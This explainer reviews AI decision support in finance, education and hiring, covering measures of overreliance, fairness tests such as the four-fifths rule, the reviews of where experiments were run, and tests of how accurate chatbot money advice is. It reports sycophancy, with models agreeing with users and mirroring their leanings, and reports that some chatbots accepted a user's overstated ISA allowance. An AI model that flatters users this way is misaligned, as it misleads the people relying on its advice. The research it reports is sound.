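# AI decision support in finance, education and hiring: errors, unfair outcomes and overreliance

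## What is AI decision support, and how are its harms measured?

In AI decision support, an AI system supplies advice, a score or a ranking, and a person or an institution makes the decision. A credit model that rates loan applicants is decision support when a bank employee reads the rating and decides whether to lend. So is a chatbot's answer to someone wondering whether to change jobs. Under full automation, nobody makes a decision after the system produces its output. For example, an application that scores below a threshold triggers a rejection email.

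Some arrangements fall in between. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes two. In one, from stock selection, a person and an AI system each suggest a price, and the final decision depends on how much they agree. In the other, the AI system decides while people supervise. Automation researchers also use a finer scale of ten levels. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), many data-analysis systems, including ones that identify students who need help, are at about the fourth level. In these systems, the software does the whole analysis, and the user only agrees or disagrees with its recommendation.

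Whether a tool counts as decision support therefore depends on what the people around it do, and their own descriptions are unreliable. UK law treats a decision as solely automated when it has no meaningful human involvement, according to *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process with the right safeguards* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) reports that most employers told the ICO they used automated tools only for decision support, but the ICO found many tools making decisions with no real human involvement. The ICO considers involvement meaningful only if a person can change the outcome before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to do so. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers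 who automate recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that human review can become a formality when people lack time, context or skill, and that some people follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility.

### Personal advice and institutional screening

One of the two main uses of AI decision support is personal advice, which helps people decide about their own money, study or work. A saver might ask whether to pay off a mortgage early or invest the money, a school-leaver which degree to apply for, and a nurse whether to accept a post in another city. People can put all of these questions to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which takes questions on any subject and has not been set up or licensed as an adviser in one field.

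Institutional screening is decision support that helps a bank, school or employer make decisions about other people. A lender's model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, and a loan officer reads the estimate. A college's software marks students who may fall behind, and an adviser chooses whom to call. A résumé scanner moves applications with certain keywords to the top of the pile, and a recruiter reads from the top.

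A person who asks an AI tool for advice lives with the result, but can see the answer and question it before acting on it. When an institution uses a tool to screen applicants, usually only the institution sees the output. The applicants may not know that a tool was used, so they are less able to challenge a bad score before it harms them.

### How a system arrives at a recommendation

A scoring model is built from past records. In lending, each record describes a borrower (income, debts, missed payments) and states whether that borrower repaid. Training software searches for the weights that make the model's predictions best match the recorded outcomes. In logistic regression, a standard technique, the model multiplies each item by its weight, adds the results into a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of −2 gives a 12% chance of default, and the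 bank chooses the percentage above which it refuses the loan or looks more closely. More elaborate models use calculations that are harder to interpret. With either kind of model, the developer leaves part of the choice of criteria to the computer's analysis of the data. *Select Issues* (2023), from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, characterises AI in employment this way. The records limit what a model can learn. A model trained on who was hired learns to imitate earlier recruiters, including their prejudices, while records of who repaid cover only people to whom the bank agreed to lend.

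Developers train a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, on a vast body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. A suggestion to buy an index fund is thus a likely continuation of the question, shaped by what people have written about investing and by what raters liked. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that raters often preferred confident-sounding answers whether or not they were correct, and that this kind of training can strengthen sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

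Those probabilities all depend on the text so far, so changing the question can change the answer. A loan application form has fixed fields, so the applicant's wording doesn't affect the score, but chatbot users choose what to include and how to phrase it. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Should I take a career risk by quitting my job?", which leaves out the asker's savings, dependants and other offers. According to the paper, LLMs rarely ask for such details and tend to fill the gaps themselves and commit to an answer. LLMs also mirror the user's leanings. Two people with the same job and prospects may each get back a version of their own view if one calls the job draining and the other calls it secure. Wording also matters in hiring when an employer uses an LLM to screen applicants, because the input includes both the instruction to the model and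 the style of the résumé.

### Errors, unfair outcomes and misplaced reliance

An error is a recommendation that is factually wrong or that later turns out to be wrong. A chatbot may misstate a tax allowance. A credit model may reject someone who would have repaid, or approve someone who defaults. Banks can see wrong approvals more easily than wrong rejections, because they record defaults but have no repayment record for applicants they rejected. Employers have the same problem with the candidates they turn down.

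A system can produce unfair outcomes by treating two people in the same position differently because of their sex, race or another personal trait. It can also apply a neutral rule to everybody that disproportionately harms one group, which US law calls disparate impact. The EEOC gives the example of a physical agility test that is given to all applicants but may screen out far more women than men.

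Overreliance means following AI output more than its quality warrants, for example by accepting a wrong recommendation. Underreliance means rejecting correct output that would have improved the decision. Both terms describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. A questionnaire about trust is weak evidence of overreliance because people sometimes follow a system they distrust when they are short of time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed experiments that measured the behavior itself, and only 22 of 729 search results met its criteria. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices as participants, so this literature provides much less evidence about experienced loan officers or recruiters.

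Where a right answer exists, the measurement is simple. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI advice and answers again. Suppose the task is to judge old loan applications whose outcomes the experimenter knows. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four possible results for the cases in which person and system disagree:

| First answer | AI advice | Person keeps the answer | Person switches |
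|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Underreliance | Correct reliance on AI |

If a person's first answer matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the advice or ignored it. Some researchers still count every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, even when the participant had already made the same mistake unaided, which produces a higher figure from the same behaviour. Raees and Papangelis found no settled set of measures across their 22 studies, so overreliance rates from different experiments often can't be compared.

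For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. A saver who thinks she needs £300,000 for retirement, gets an estimate of £500,000 from the system and settles on £400,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Whether she moved too far or not far enough depends on how much she will need.

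For many personal questions there is no such figure, even in hindsight. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, point out that most work on reliance uses objective questions, while many daily decisions depend on personal trade-offs. Ibrahim and colleagues name career guidance as an area with no clear benchmark for a correct answer. For the nurse with the offer in another city, the salary after tax is a matter of fact, and a wrong figure is an error. But she has to judge how much the extra pay is worth against living near her parents. If she follows a chatbot's recommendation to move, an observer has no correct answer to use in deciding whether she relied on it too much. Overreliance is also harder to measure in a conversation, which may run to twenty exchanges with no first answer on record and no single recommendation to accept. The model's replies may even include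 arguments for both sides.

Researchers have proposed two ways around this. Ibrahim and colleagues would check whether the user achieved their goal, weeks later if necessary. That seems sensible for a budget or a study plan, but it is less reliable for a job move, because nobody observes how the nurse would have fared had she stayed. Cheng and colleagues look instead at how people ask, and separate requests for a decision from requests for options or considerations to weigh. Their method can handle large datasets (they applied it to 68,000 prompts in public usage data), but it measures how much judgment people try to hand over, and a user who asks a chatbot to decide may still ignore the reply.

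### Two basic measures of fairness

In a paired test, a tester gives a model two inputs that differ only in a personal trait and compares the outputs. For example, the tester makes two copies of a résumé, puts the name Claire Sullivan on one and Latoya Jackson on the other, and has the model score both. One pair proves little, particularly with an LLM, which can score the same résumé differently on two runs. Testers therefore repeat the comparison over many résumés and names and look for a consistent gap. The names must have caused any such gap, because nothing else differed.

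That control also limits the test. A name can suggest social class or age as well as race, so the gap may not be about race alone. More seriously, the tester has removed the differences between real applicants from the two groups, such as their colleges, postcodes and career breaks, so the test misses the harm that a neutral rule does through those differences. A paired test also doesn't show whether the scores are any good, because a model that rates both copies equally badly will pass.

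The selection rate is the share of a group's members who actually receive the favourable outcome. If a screening tool passes 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 40 of 200 from another, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the lower divided by the higher is 0.67. Under the 1978 US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact, also called disparate impact. To meet that threshold, the tool would have had to pass at least 48 applicants from the second group.

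The EEOC's 2023 document calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". One limitation is that the rule ignores the number of applicants. If 6 of 20 applicants pass from one group and 4 of 20 from the other, the ratio is 0.67, but chance alone would often produce a gap of two people. With the same pass rates and 200 applicants in each group, chance would produce a gap this large only two or three times in a hundred. With 20,000 in each group and pass rates of 30% and 27%, the ratio is 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold, but chance is not a plausible explanation and 600 fewer people from the second group have passed. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), a large gap may not count if the numbers are small, and a smaller one may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. A smaller gap may also count if the employer has discouraged one group from applying,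 since the pass rate leaves out people who never applied.

The rule may soon disappear from the EEOC's guidance. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the agency planned to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. If the guidelines are rescinded, the statute would still ban disparate impact, and anyone with the applicant counts could still do the calculation.

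Selection rates don't show who could do the job. If 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second had the necessary licence, a tool that passed exactly those 100 would still score 0.67. A tool can also have equal selection rates while picking well in one group and almost at random in the other. Checking for this requires data on how people later performed, and when performance differs between the groups, fairness measures based on that data can conflict.

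The paired test and the selection rate can also give opposite results for the same tool. A résumé screener that rejects anyone with a career break of more than a year would treat a man's résumé and an identical one with a woman's name the same way, so a paired test would find no difference. But if a larger share of the women than of the men who apply have taken such a break to raise children, the women's selection rate will be lower, perhaps far below four-fifths of the men's.

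## Why are finance, education and hiring treated as typical cases?

Papers on AI decision support often open with a list of fields, but the lists differ. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists healthcare, finance, criminal justice and hiring. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) lists healthcare, finance and education. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) lists healthcare, law and public administration, and *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mentions healthcare and criminal justice. Healthcare is on all four lists, finance on two, and education and hiring on one each. Authors can choose any examples, so these lists are weak evidence of which fields researchers study. Literature reviews are better evidence, because the reviewers collected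 the studies and recorded which decision each one dealt with.

### Where researchers have run the experiments

Lai and colleagues surveyed over 100 papers in which people worked on a decision with AI help. They found the papers by searching the 2018 to 2021 proceedings of seven conferences on human-computer interaction, algorithmic fairness and language processing, and by following up references. Their table of tasks cites 15 papers under finance and business, 12 under law and civic matters, 8 under medicine and 7 under education.

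The finance heading covers work as varied as sales forecasts, marketing emails and choosing which passengers to move off an overbooked flight, and only four of the 15 papers involve loans. In most of the education papers, participants forecast grades or dropout or decide on admissions, though one paper uses questions from a law school entrance test. No paper in the table has a hiring task. The closest are one about promotion and one in which participants guess a person's occupation from a short biography.

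Lai and colleagues attribute the choice of cases to the availability of data. Many researchers study recidivism (whether a defendant will reoffend) because popular datasets of defendants already exist. AI in hiring has caused much public concern, but researchers have studied it relatively little because they lack datasets.

In *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2024) adapted the same headings for a wider search of five databases, covering 2013 to June 2023. They included 105 articles containing 108 decision tasks.

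| Field | Lai and colleagues (papers) | Gomez and colleagues (tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and healthcare | 8 | 26 |
| Finance and business | 15 | 15 |
| Law | 12 | 6 |
| Education | 7 | 1 |
| Hiring, promotion and other staffing | 1 | 2 |

Healthcare jumped partly because Gomez and colleagues included medical databases in their search, as they acknowledge. They also included only studies in which participants completed a whole decision, whereas Lai and colleagues accepted studies of perceptions, such as whether an algorithm seemed fair. That may explain some of the fall in education. In the one education task that remained, participants saw a student's data and the system's forecast of a pass or fail before making their own forecast. The finance totals match, but seven of Gomez and colleagues' 15 finance tasks concern housing and only three concern lending.

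Salimzadeh and colleagues looked at 127 articles on human-computer interaction from January 2019 to August 2022. Their annotations, released as *The Annotation of the Complexity and Diverse Features of Decision Tasks* (Salimzadeh, 2024), record the field, the type of task and the expertise it needs. Four tasks dominate the collection: predicting recidivism, approving loans, recommending films and classifying images. Loan decisions are therefore typical of it, but decisions about students or job applicants are not, although Salimzadeh and colleagues do give an example in which participants approve or reject job applications.

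These three searches ended in 2021, 2022 and mid-2023, so few of the experiments can have used current chatbots. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 in which an LLM supports a decision and a person stays involved. Medicine is again the most common field, with 29 papers, followed by recommender systems with 8 and data science with 7. Finance, education and hiring are not among the leading fields, although one paper used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to predict which employees would leave. Not all of the papers are experiments on people, because Chappidi and colleagues also included systems designed for human review that users may never have tried.

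A different search term gives a different mix of applications. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) covers 54 experiments that use the phrase "human-AI teaming" in the title or keywords. Games are the most common application with 10 papers, followed by classification with 8, and aviation, military and space with 7. Education has 6, while finance and hiring are not on the list of common applications.

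Fanfani, Ipsaro Palesi and Nesi (2026), in *Human-Centered AI for Decision Support Systems*, sorted 90 papers from 2015 to 2025 into nine fields, none of which is education or hiring. They put a system that classifies students' learning styles under "smart living and infrastructures" and a study of tax advice under "smart economy". The database had linked 64 of the 1,979 records from their initial search to the United Nations goal on education, but only one of those 64 was selected. The number of health records fell almost as steeply, from 308 to 8. Fanfani and colleagues gave priority to highly ranked journals and dropped papers that overlapped with others, so a field missing from their list may still have been studied.

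Medicine is the best candidate for the typical case if we go by number of studies. Criminal justice was prominent in the earlier reviews, largely because of the recidivism datasets. Finance is well represented if the category includes house prices and sales forecasts. These collections contain hardly any experiments on hiring, and the number on education depends heavily on who did the search.

### Lay participants and simplified tasks

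People in finance experiments have often never worked in finance. Gomez and colleagues found non-expert participants in 60 of the 108 tasks. In 39 of the 105 articles, the researchers had no working AI model and made up its recommendations. This lets them control when the advice is wrong, but made-up errors may not resemble a real model's. Salimzadeh and colleagues explain that experts are expensive and hard to recruit. Researchers therefore use crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, and simplify the decisions enough for them to make.

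In income prediction, for example, the participant reads a short profile and guesses whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The threshold comes from a popular public dataset, and Lai and colleagues call it outdated and somewhat arbitrary. A lender might want to estimate an applicant's income, but would have no reason to ask only whether it exceeds $50,000.

To measure how much information participants had to deal with, Salimzadeh and colleagues counted each visible feature as one item, and added the AI prediction and any explanation of it. Apart from a minority of extreme cases, the tasks averaged 6.9 items. House-price tasks had between 9 and 12. A mortgage file or an experienced applicant's CV contains far more. The difference could matter for overreliance, because in one experiment they summarise, participants who saw more features were worse at spotting the model's errors.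 In another experiment, however, complexity made no difference because participants learned as they went along. Loan officers have had years to learn, so it isn't obvious which result applies to them.

The reviewers also disagree about how much is at stake in these experiments. Lai and colleagues write that most studies focus on high-stakes fields, while Salimzadeh and colleagues classified 54.8% of tasks as low-stakes, 39.7% as high-stakes and the rest as covering both. Their samples differ, and so do their methods. Lai and colleagues judged stakes mainly by field, counting finance as high-stakes, whereas Salimzadeh and colleagues judged the task itself and classified guessing a house price as low-stakes. The task-based approach seems closer to what a participant experiences, but it required a lot of judgment because 67.7% of the studies did not specify the stakes.

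For institutional screening, the main weakness of this research is that its participants are crowd workers. Unlike them, a loan officer answers to a manager, handles similar files every week and may have to explain a bad loan a year later. Some researchers pay for correct answers and deduct money for wrong ones, but the sums are small compared with the cost of a default or a lawsuit. Experience might make the officer quicker to notice bad advice, while a heavy caseload might lead them to accept it. An experiment with crowd workers can't show which effect is stronger.

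Lay participants are much less of a problem in studies of personal advice, because most people who ask a chatbot about their pension are lay people too. The weakness is the task, because participants usually judge a stranger's loan or a house they will never live in, and the researcher already knows the right answer. Lai and colleagues note that most studies use such tasks because the field has concentrated on improving accuracy. A person choosing a degree, by contrast, has to live with the choice. Someone who follows bad advice about a stranger's house might be more careful with their own money, or less careful if the decision frightens them and the chatbot sounds sure.

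Some experiments use proxy tasks, in which participants predict the model's output instead of making a decision. This tests whether they understand the model. Salimzadeh and colleagues put the share of such studies at 14% in their results and 25% in their discussion, and warn that findings from proxy tasks may not carry over to real decisions.

### What the three fields share

Finance, education and hiring are grouped together because a single decision in these fields can have lasting effects on a person's life. One refused mortgage or rejected application makes little difference to a bank, university or employer that handles thousands, but it can change several years of the applicant's life. People also make such decisions for themselves, and someone who takes out the wrong pension or enrols on the wrong course often can't easily undo it.

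Feedback in these fields is slow, and often it never comes. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether the forecast was right. A saver may wait thirty years, and even then won't know how much of the result was luck. A student who chose nursing over engineering never finds out how engineering would have gone, and a bank never finds out whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. Without feedback, neither advisers nor the people they advise can learn from experience when to trust the system, so a tool can stay in use for years with unnoticed errors.

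All three fields have a history of open discrimination. Many US states required separate schools for Black and white children until the Supreme Court ruled against segregation in 1954. Congress banned job discrimination by race and sex in 1964, and credit discrimination by sex and marital status in 1974. Old records and writing can carry the effects of such practices into a model. The EU's list of high-risk AI uses includes credit scoring, admissions and recruitment.

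Human advice is also scarce. A school counsellor in the US commonly has several hundred students, and many job applicants have no adviser at all. International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* (2026) reports a Fidelity International survey in which 40% of UK respondents said they used a financial adviser or wealth manager. The respondents were already investors, so the share among all adults is probably lower. For someone with no adviser, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a relative, a web forum or a guess. The chatbot's answer could be better than any of those even if it is worse than a good adviser's.

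Medicine has all of these features to some degree, since patients can face irreversible choices, unequal treatment and long waits for a doctor. Criminal justice has most of them. Finance, education and hiring are therefore not a distinct class, but they are practical for studying decision support because the same person often gets advice from AI and is also assessed by it. A graduate can ask a chatbot which jobs to apply for and then have an employer's software rank the application. A borrower can ask how large a mortgage to take, and a lender's model then scores the request. In criminal justice, a court's software may rate a defendant's risk, but defendants rarely use a chatbot to help them choose between sentences.

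### How many people ask AI about money

Lloyds Banking Group, one of the UK's largest banks, has estimated that 28 million UK adults use AI to help manage their money. Managing money can mean anything from tracking a food budget to picking shares, so the estimate doesn't show how many people let AI influence a large decision.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, asked more specific questions about investing. Its sample was 666 adults aged 18 to 40 (Panayi, *Young investors trust AI more than TV or social media*) who either held investments or planned to buy some within a year (Faridi, 2026, *Younger UK Consumers Reportedly Trust AI More Than Finfluencers And Media*). The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, published in August 2026, reports 56% trust in AI tools, compared with 47% in TV and radio, 46% in the press and 29% in social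 media influencers. Among the less experienced investors, four in five had used AI for help with investing, and about two-thirds did so "occasionally or regularly".

Many respondents were wrong about their legal protection. The FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but 44% believed its regulation covers AI-generated financial information. If the 666 respondents were a random sample, the true share would probably lie between 40% and 48%. About a third (32%) wrongly expected compensation from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays customers of failed firms, or from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints. People who believe they are protected have less reason to check an answer before they act on it.

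International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports more encouraging answers from the same survey: 73% acknowledged that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood the need to check the sources it refers to. Yet 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% of the sample thought this was fine while also understanding the need to check sources. Some of them may have meant that AI is good enough once they have checked its sources. Others may know they should check but not do it. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of what they did.

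Fidelity's figures are much lower. Its 2026 survey covered 13,000 retail investors (individuals who invest their own money) in Europe and Asia Pacific. International Adviser reported that 23% of those in the UK used generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to help with investment decisions, including 36% of those aged 18 to 34, 29% of those aged 35 to 54, and 5% of those over 55. Age explains only part of the gap with the FCA's four in five, since the share in even Fidelity's youngest group is less than half of that. The FCA's figure is for less experienced investors and includes anyone who had ever used AI for help with investing, which might mean asking once what a bond is. Fidelity asked about support for investment choices. Anyone quoting either figure as "the share of young investors who use AI" would need to add what the survey asked.

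The largest number comes from OpenAI, which says more than 200 million users ask ChatGPT financial questions each month, according to Quartz. OpenAI counted its own users, and it presumably counted a question about how inflation works the same as one about selling a house.

These figures all concern money, and they are a poor guide to how many people ask AI about study or work. Most people think about spending every month, but choose a degree once or twice and change jobs every few years. A monthly count will therefore make money questions look more common than career questions, even if just as many people rely on AI when choosing a degree or job. Counts of employers have a similar problem. A retailer that screens 100,000 applications a year and a café that screens ten each count as one employer, so the share of employers that use a screening tool can differ greatly from the share of applicants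 assessed by one.

In May 2026 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users link their financial accounts through Plaid, which connects apps to more than 12,000 institutions, including Chase, Schwab and Fidelity. ChatGPT can then analyse balances, transactions, investments and debts, and a dashboard shows spending, subscriptions, upcoming bills and investment performance. Access is read-only, so ChatGPT can't move money, and it can't see full account numbers. When a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the data within 30 days. The feature launched as a preview for US subscribers to the $100-a-month Pro plan, and OpenAI said it would gather feedback before extending it to the cheaper Plus plan.

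One of OpenAI's sample prompts is a request for a plan to buy a house within five years. Linked accounts would supply the savings and debts that a chatbot otherwise has to guess, which should remove one source of error. The accounts don't show whether the user's job is secure or whether a parent will soon need care, and an answer that includes the user's exact balance may seem better informed than it is.

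OpenAI also plans to connect ChatGPT to Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software. ChatGPT could then estimate how selling shares would affect a user's tax bill, or how likely the user is to get a particular credit card. With the credit card estimate, one AI system would be giving personal advice by predicting the result of a lender's screening.

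## How often is AI financial advice wrong or generic?

A chatbot's answer to a money question can fail in three ways. It can get a fact wrong, such as by giving the wrong tax allowance or recommending a savings account that doesn't exist. It can use the right facts but make a mistake in the calculation. Or it can be accurate but still be bad advice for the person who asked. For example, shares have usually beaten cash over long periods, but someone who may lose their job next month could have to sell them at a loss to pay the rent.

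Most published error rates cover facts and calculations, because testers can check these against official sources. Whether advice suits a client is harder to test, because two competent advisers may recommend different portfolios for the same person.

### False facts and wrong calculations

In September 2025, Which?, a UK consumer organisation, asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Its experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which covers warnings such as a suggestion to see a professional. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. These scores cover all the topics, not just money, although MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* described the test as one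 of "common personal finance queries".

In one money question, the tester deliberately overstated the annual limit on paying into ISAs (tax-free savings and investment accounts), asking how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance". The real limit is £20,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the error and advised on investing the full £25,000, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it.

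In 2026, Which? took 15 questions from search trends, all about money, and put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, and to the AI Overviews in Google's search results. Gemini scored highest for accuracy, at 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest, at 58%. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that doesn't exist and referred the tester to the Pensions Advisory Service, which has closed. The tools did best on questions with a standard answer that is easy to find online, such as how much the state pension is worth.

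Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said it got different results with ChatGPT's search tool switched on. Both criticisms are fair, and a gap of two or three points between tools means little in a test this small. Josh Wilson, who ran the test, replies in an interview with Rowe (*Can AI replace financial advice?*) that even if only one user in 20 gets such answers, the scope for harm is enormous. That is a good reason to take the errors seriously, but 15 questions are too few to estimate how common they are.

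The best-known figure, that AI gets 57% of financial questions wrong, comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026) by Saturn, a UK company that sells AI software to financial advice firms. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes the method. Saturn asked 18 models the same 121 questions, five times each, on subjects such as debt, student loans, mortgages and pensions, and left one retired model out of the averages. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The average pass rate was 43%. It was 54% on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 12% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules with precise figures.

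More than half of the 57% of answers that failed were incomplete. Of all failures, 18.4% lacked a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Made-up rules accounted for 6.1% of failures and outdated guidance for 2.3%, or about 3.5% and 1.3% of all answers if Saturn put each failure in only one category. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) and many later reports call all the failed answers wrong or inaccurate.

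Omitting a tax deadline can still be expensive, and some of the false statements were serious. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) describes pension advice from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge. Another model made up a rule that graduates can suspend their student loan repayments by moving abroad. According to Begeek's *Conseils financiers* (2026), moving could increase the payments.

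Saturn has a commercial interest in these results. Its customers are more than 750 advice firms that free chatbots could compete with, and Chen notes that Saturn has pressed the FCA to regulate AI-generated advice. Saturn also set the pass standard. Which? has a similar but weaker interest, since it sells its own money guidance to members.

Calculation errors seem to be getting rarer. Researchers at two University of Illinois campuses gave ChatGPT-3.5 and then ChatGPT-4.0 the same 21 scenarios, and financial planner Sterling Raskie assessed the advice. Gies College of Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026) reports fewer mathematical errors in the second round, and fewer again when the researchers tried a few scenarios on ChatGPT-5.0. The second round's prompt also told ChatGPT that it had a strong quantitative background, so the newer model may not explain all of that round's improvement.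 Raskie still found the overall advice inadequate.

An AI tool can also do the arithmetic correctly and still give the wrong total if it uses an outdated tax rate. In the 2026 Which? test, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. A higher-rate taxpayer with a taxable gain of £10,000 on shares now owes 24%, or £2,400, but the old 20% rate gives £2,000. Preventing this kind of error requires current rules, because checking the arithmetic won't reveal it. In tests of a small personal-finance model, *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) found that false details were most common in tax and insurance and least common in budgeting and debt management.

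### Why the error rates differ so much

In October 2025, Investing Insiders, a financial education company, asked AI tools 100 questions in another UK test. MoneyWeek reports that 56% of the answers were correct, 27% were misleading and 17% were incorrect.

| Test | Questions | Tools or models | Grading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which?, 2025 | 40, only some on money | 6 | Marks on five criteria | 55–71% overall |
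| Investing Insiders, 2025 | 100 on money | Several AI tools | Correct, misleading or incorrect | 56% correct |
| Which?, 2026 | 15 on money | 5, free versions | Marks on five criteria | 60–68% overall |
| Saturn, 2026 | 121 on money, five times each | 17 in the averages | Every required point present | 43% passed |

Much of the difference comes from grading. Which? gave partial credit, so Gemini's accuracy score of 67% means that it lost a third of the marks, not that a third of its answers were wrong. Saturn gave no partial credit. Suppose a good answer must cover eight points and a model includes each of them 90% of the time. The model would earn about 90% of the marks under partial credit, but if the omissions are independent, it would include all eight points only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The same answers can therefore produce an error rate of about 10% with partial credit or 57% without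 it.

How often AI gets answers wrong also depends on the questions. PLANADVISER reports that several general-purpose models passed a mock version of the CFA Level III exam, the last of three for professional investment analysts, in a study of 23 models by the wealth platform Goodfin and an academic at New York University. But exams test general principles, which change slowly, while a question about today's best savings rate needs a fact that may have changed last week. Answers can also be wrong for the user's country. When Which? asked about travel insurance and existing illnesses without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini described insurers checking the previous 60 to 180 days, as in the US. British insurers usually ask about at least the past two to five years.

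Averages across models also depend on which models the tester includes. In Saturn's test, free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, so the overall rate of 57% means that about ten of the 17 models were free. The best model, the paid Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, failed 39% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 82% of the time. Rankings also vary between tests. Perplexity came top in the 2025 Which? test and joint last in 2026. ChatGPT came second to last in the 2025 test, but Raconteur reports that it performed best for relevance and regulation in a test by the comparison site PsyFi Money.

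The models have also changed. OpenAI's default model was GPT-5 when Which? ran its first test. By the second test, OpenAI was pointing to GPT-5.5, and Saturn tested a version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has followed Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The newer models in Saturn's test generally did better than the older ones, so the latest would probably beat 61%. It is less certain how well they would do on the hard questions, which even Opus 5 failed 67% of the time. People who use a free version may not get the latest model.

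### Does the advice fit the client?

Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, asked an AI model how to structure her firm after her husband joined it. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, the model confidently recommended an S corporation, then switched to an LLC after she added more information. Harrison knew enough to keep going, but many users would have stopped at the first answer.

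In the 2026 Which? test, all five tools responded to a question about mortgage borrowing by asking for the user's salary, and three also asked about the deposit. But a model that has all the facts may still base a decision on one or two of them when many are relevant. Ross and Lo (2026) call this problem heuristic collapse and tested for it in April 2026 in *One Size Fits None*.

Ross and Lo started by inventing 1,000 clients, each with an age, income, savings, debts, number of dependants, investment timeline and several other traits, including a stated risk tolerance from conservative to aggressive. Among real people, older clients tend to have more savings, so it is hard to tell whether an adviser responded to age or savings. Ross and Lo used Latin hypercube sampling, a method that covers the whole range of each trait while keeping the traits almost unrelated. This produces some odd clients,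 such as 25-year-olds with millions in savings, but it separates the effect of each trait.

They then told four OpenAI models to act as an experienced financial adviser. The models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and the Nano, Mini and full versions of GPT-5.4. For each client, each model divided the money among 20 products and explained its choices. The products included savings accounts, government bonds, index funds, gold, cryptocurrency and a college savings plan. Ross and Lo grouped them into seven classes, such as equities and fixed income (bonds).

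To find out which facts drove the allocations, Ross and Lo fitted a simpler model, called a surrogate, for each asset class. The equities surrogate, for example, uses the client's details to predict the percentage that the LLM will put into equities. Each surrogate was either a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, or a ridge regression, which adds up weighted facts, depending on which predicted better for clients left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o's equity allocations, the surrogate explained 88% of the variation between clients. A surrogate that predicts badly is weak evidence of how the LLM decides.

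The surrogate gives each client fact a share of the importance, and the shares add up to 1. The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

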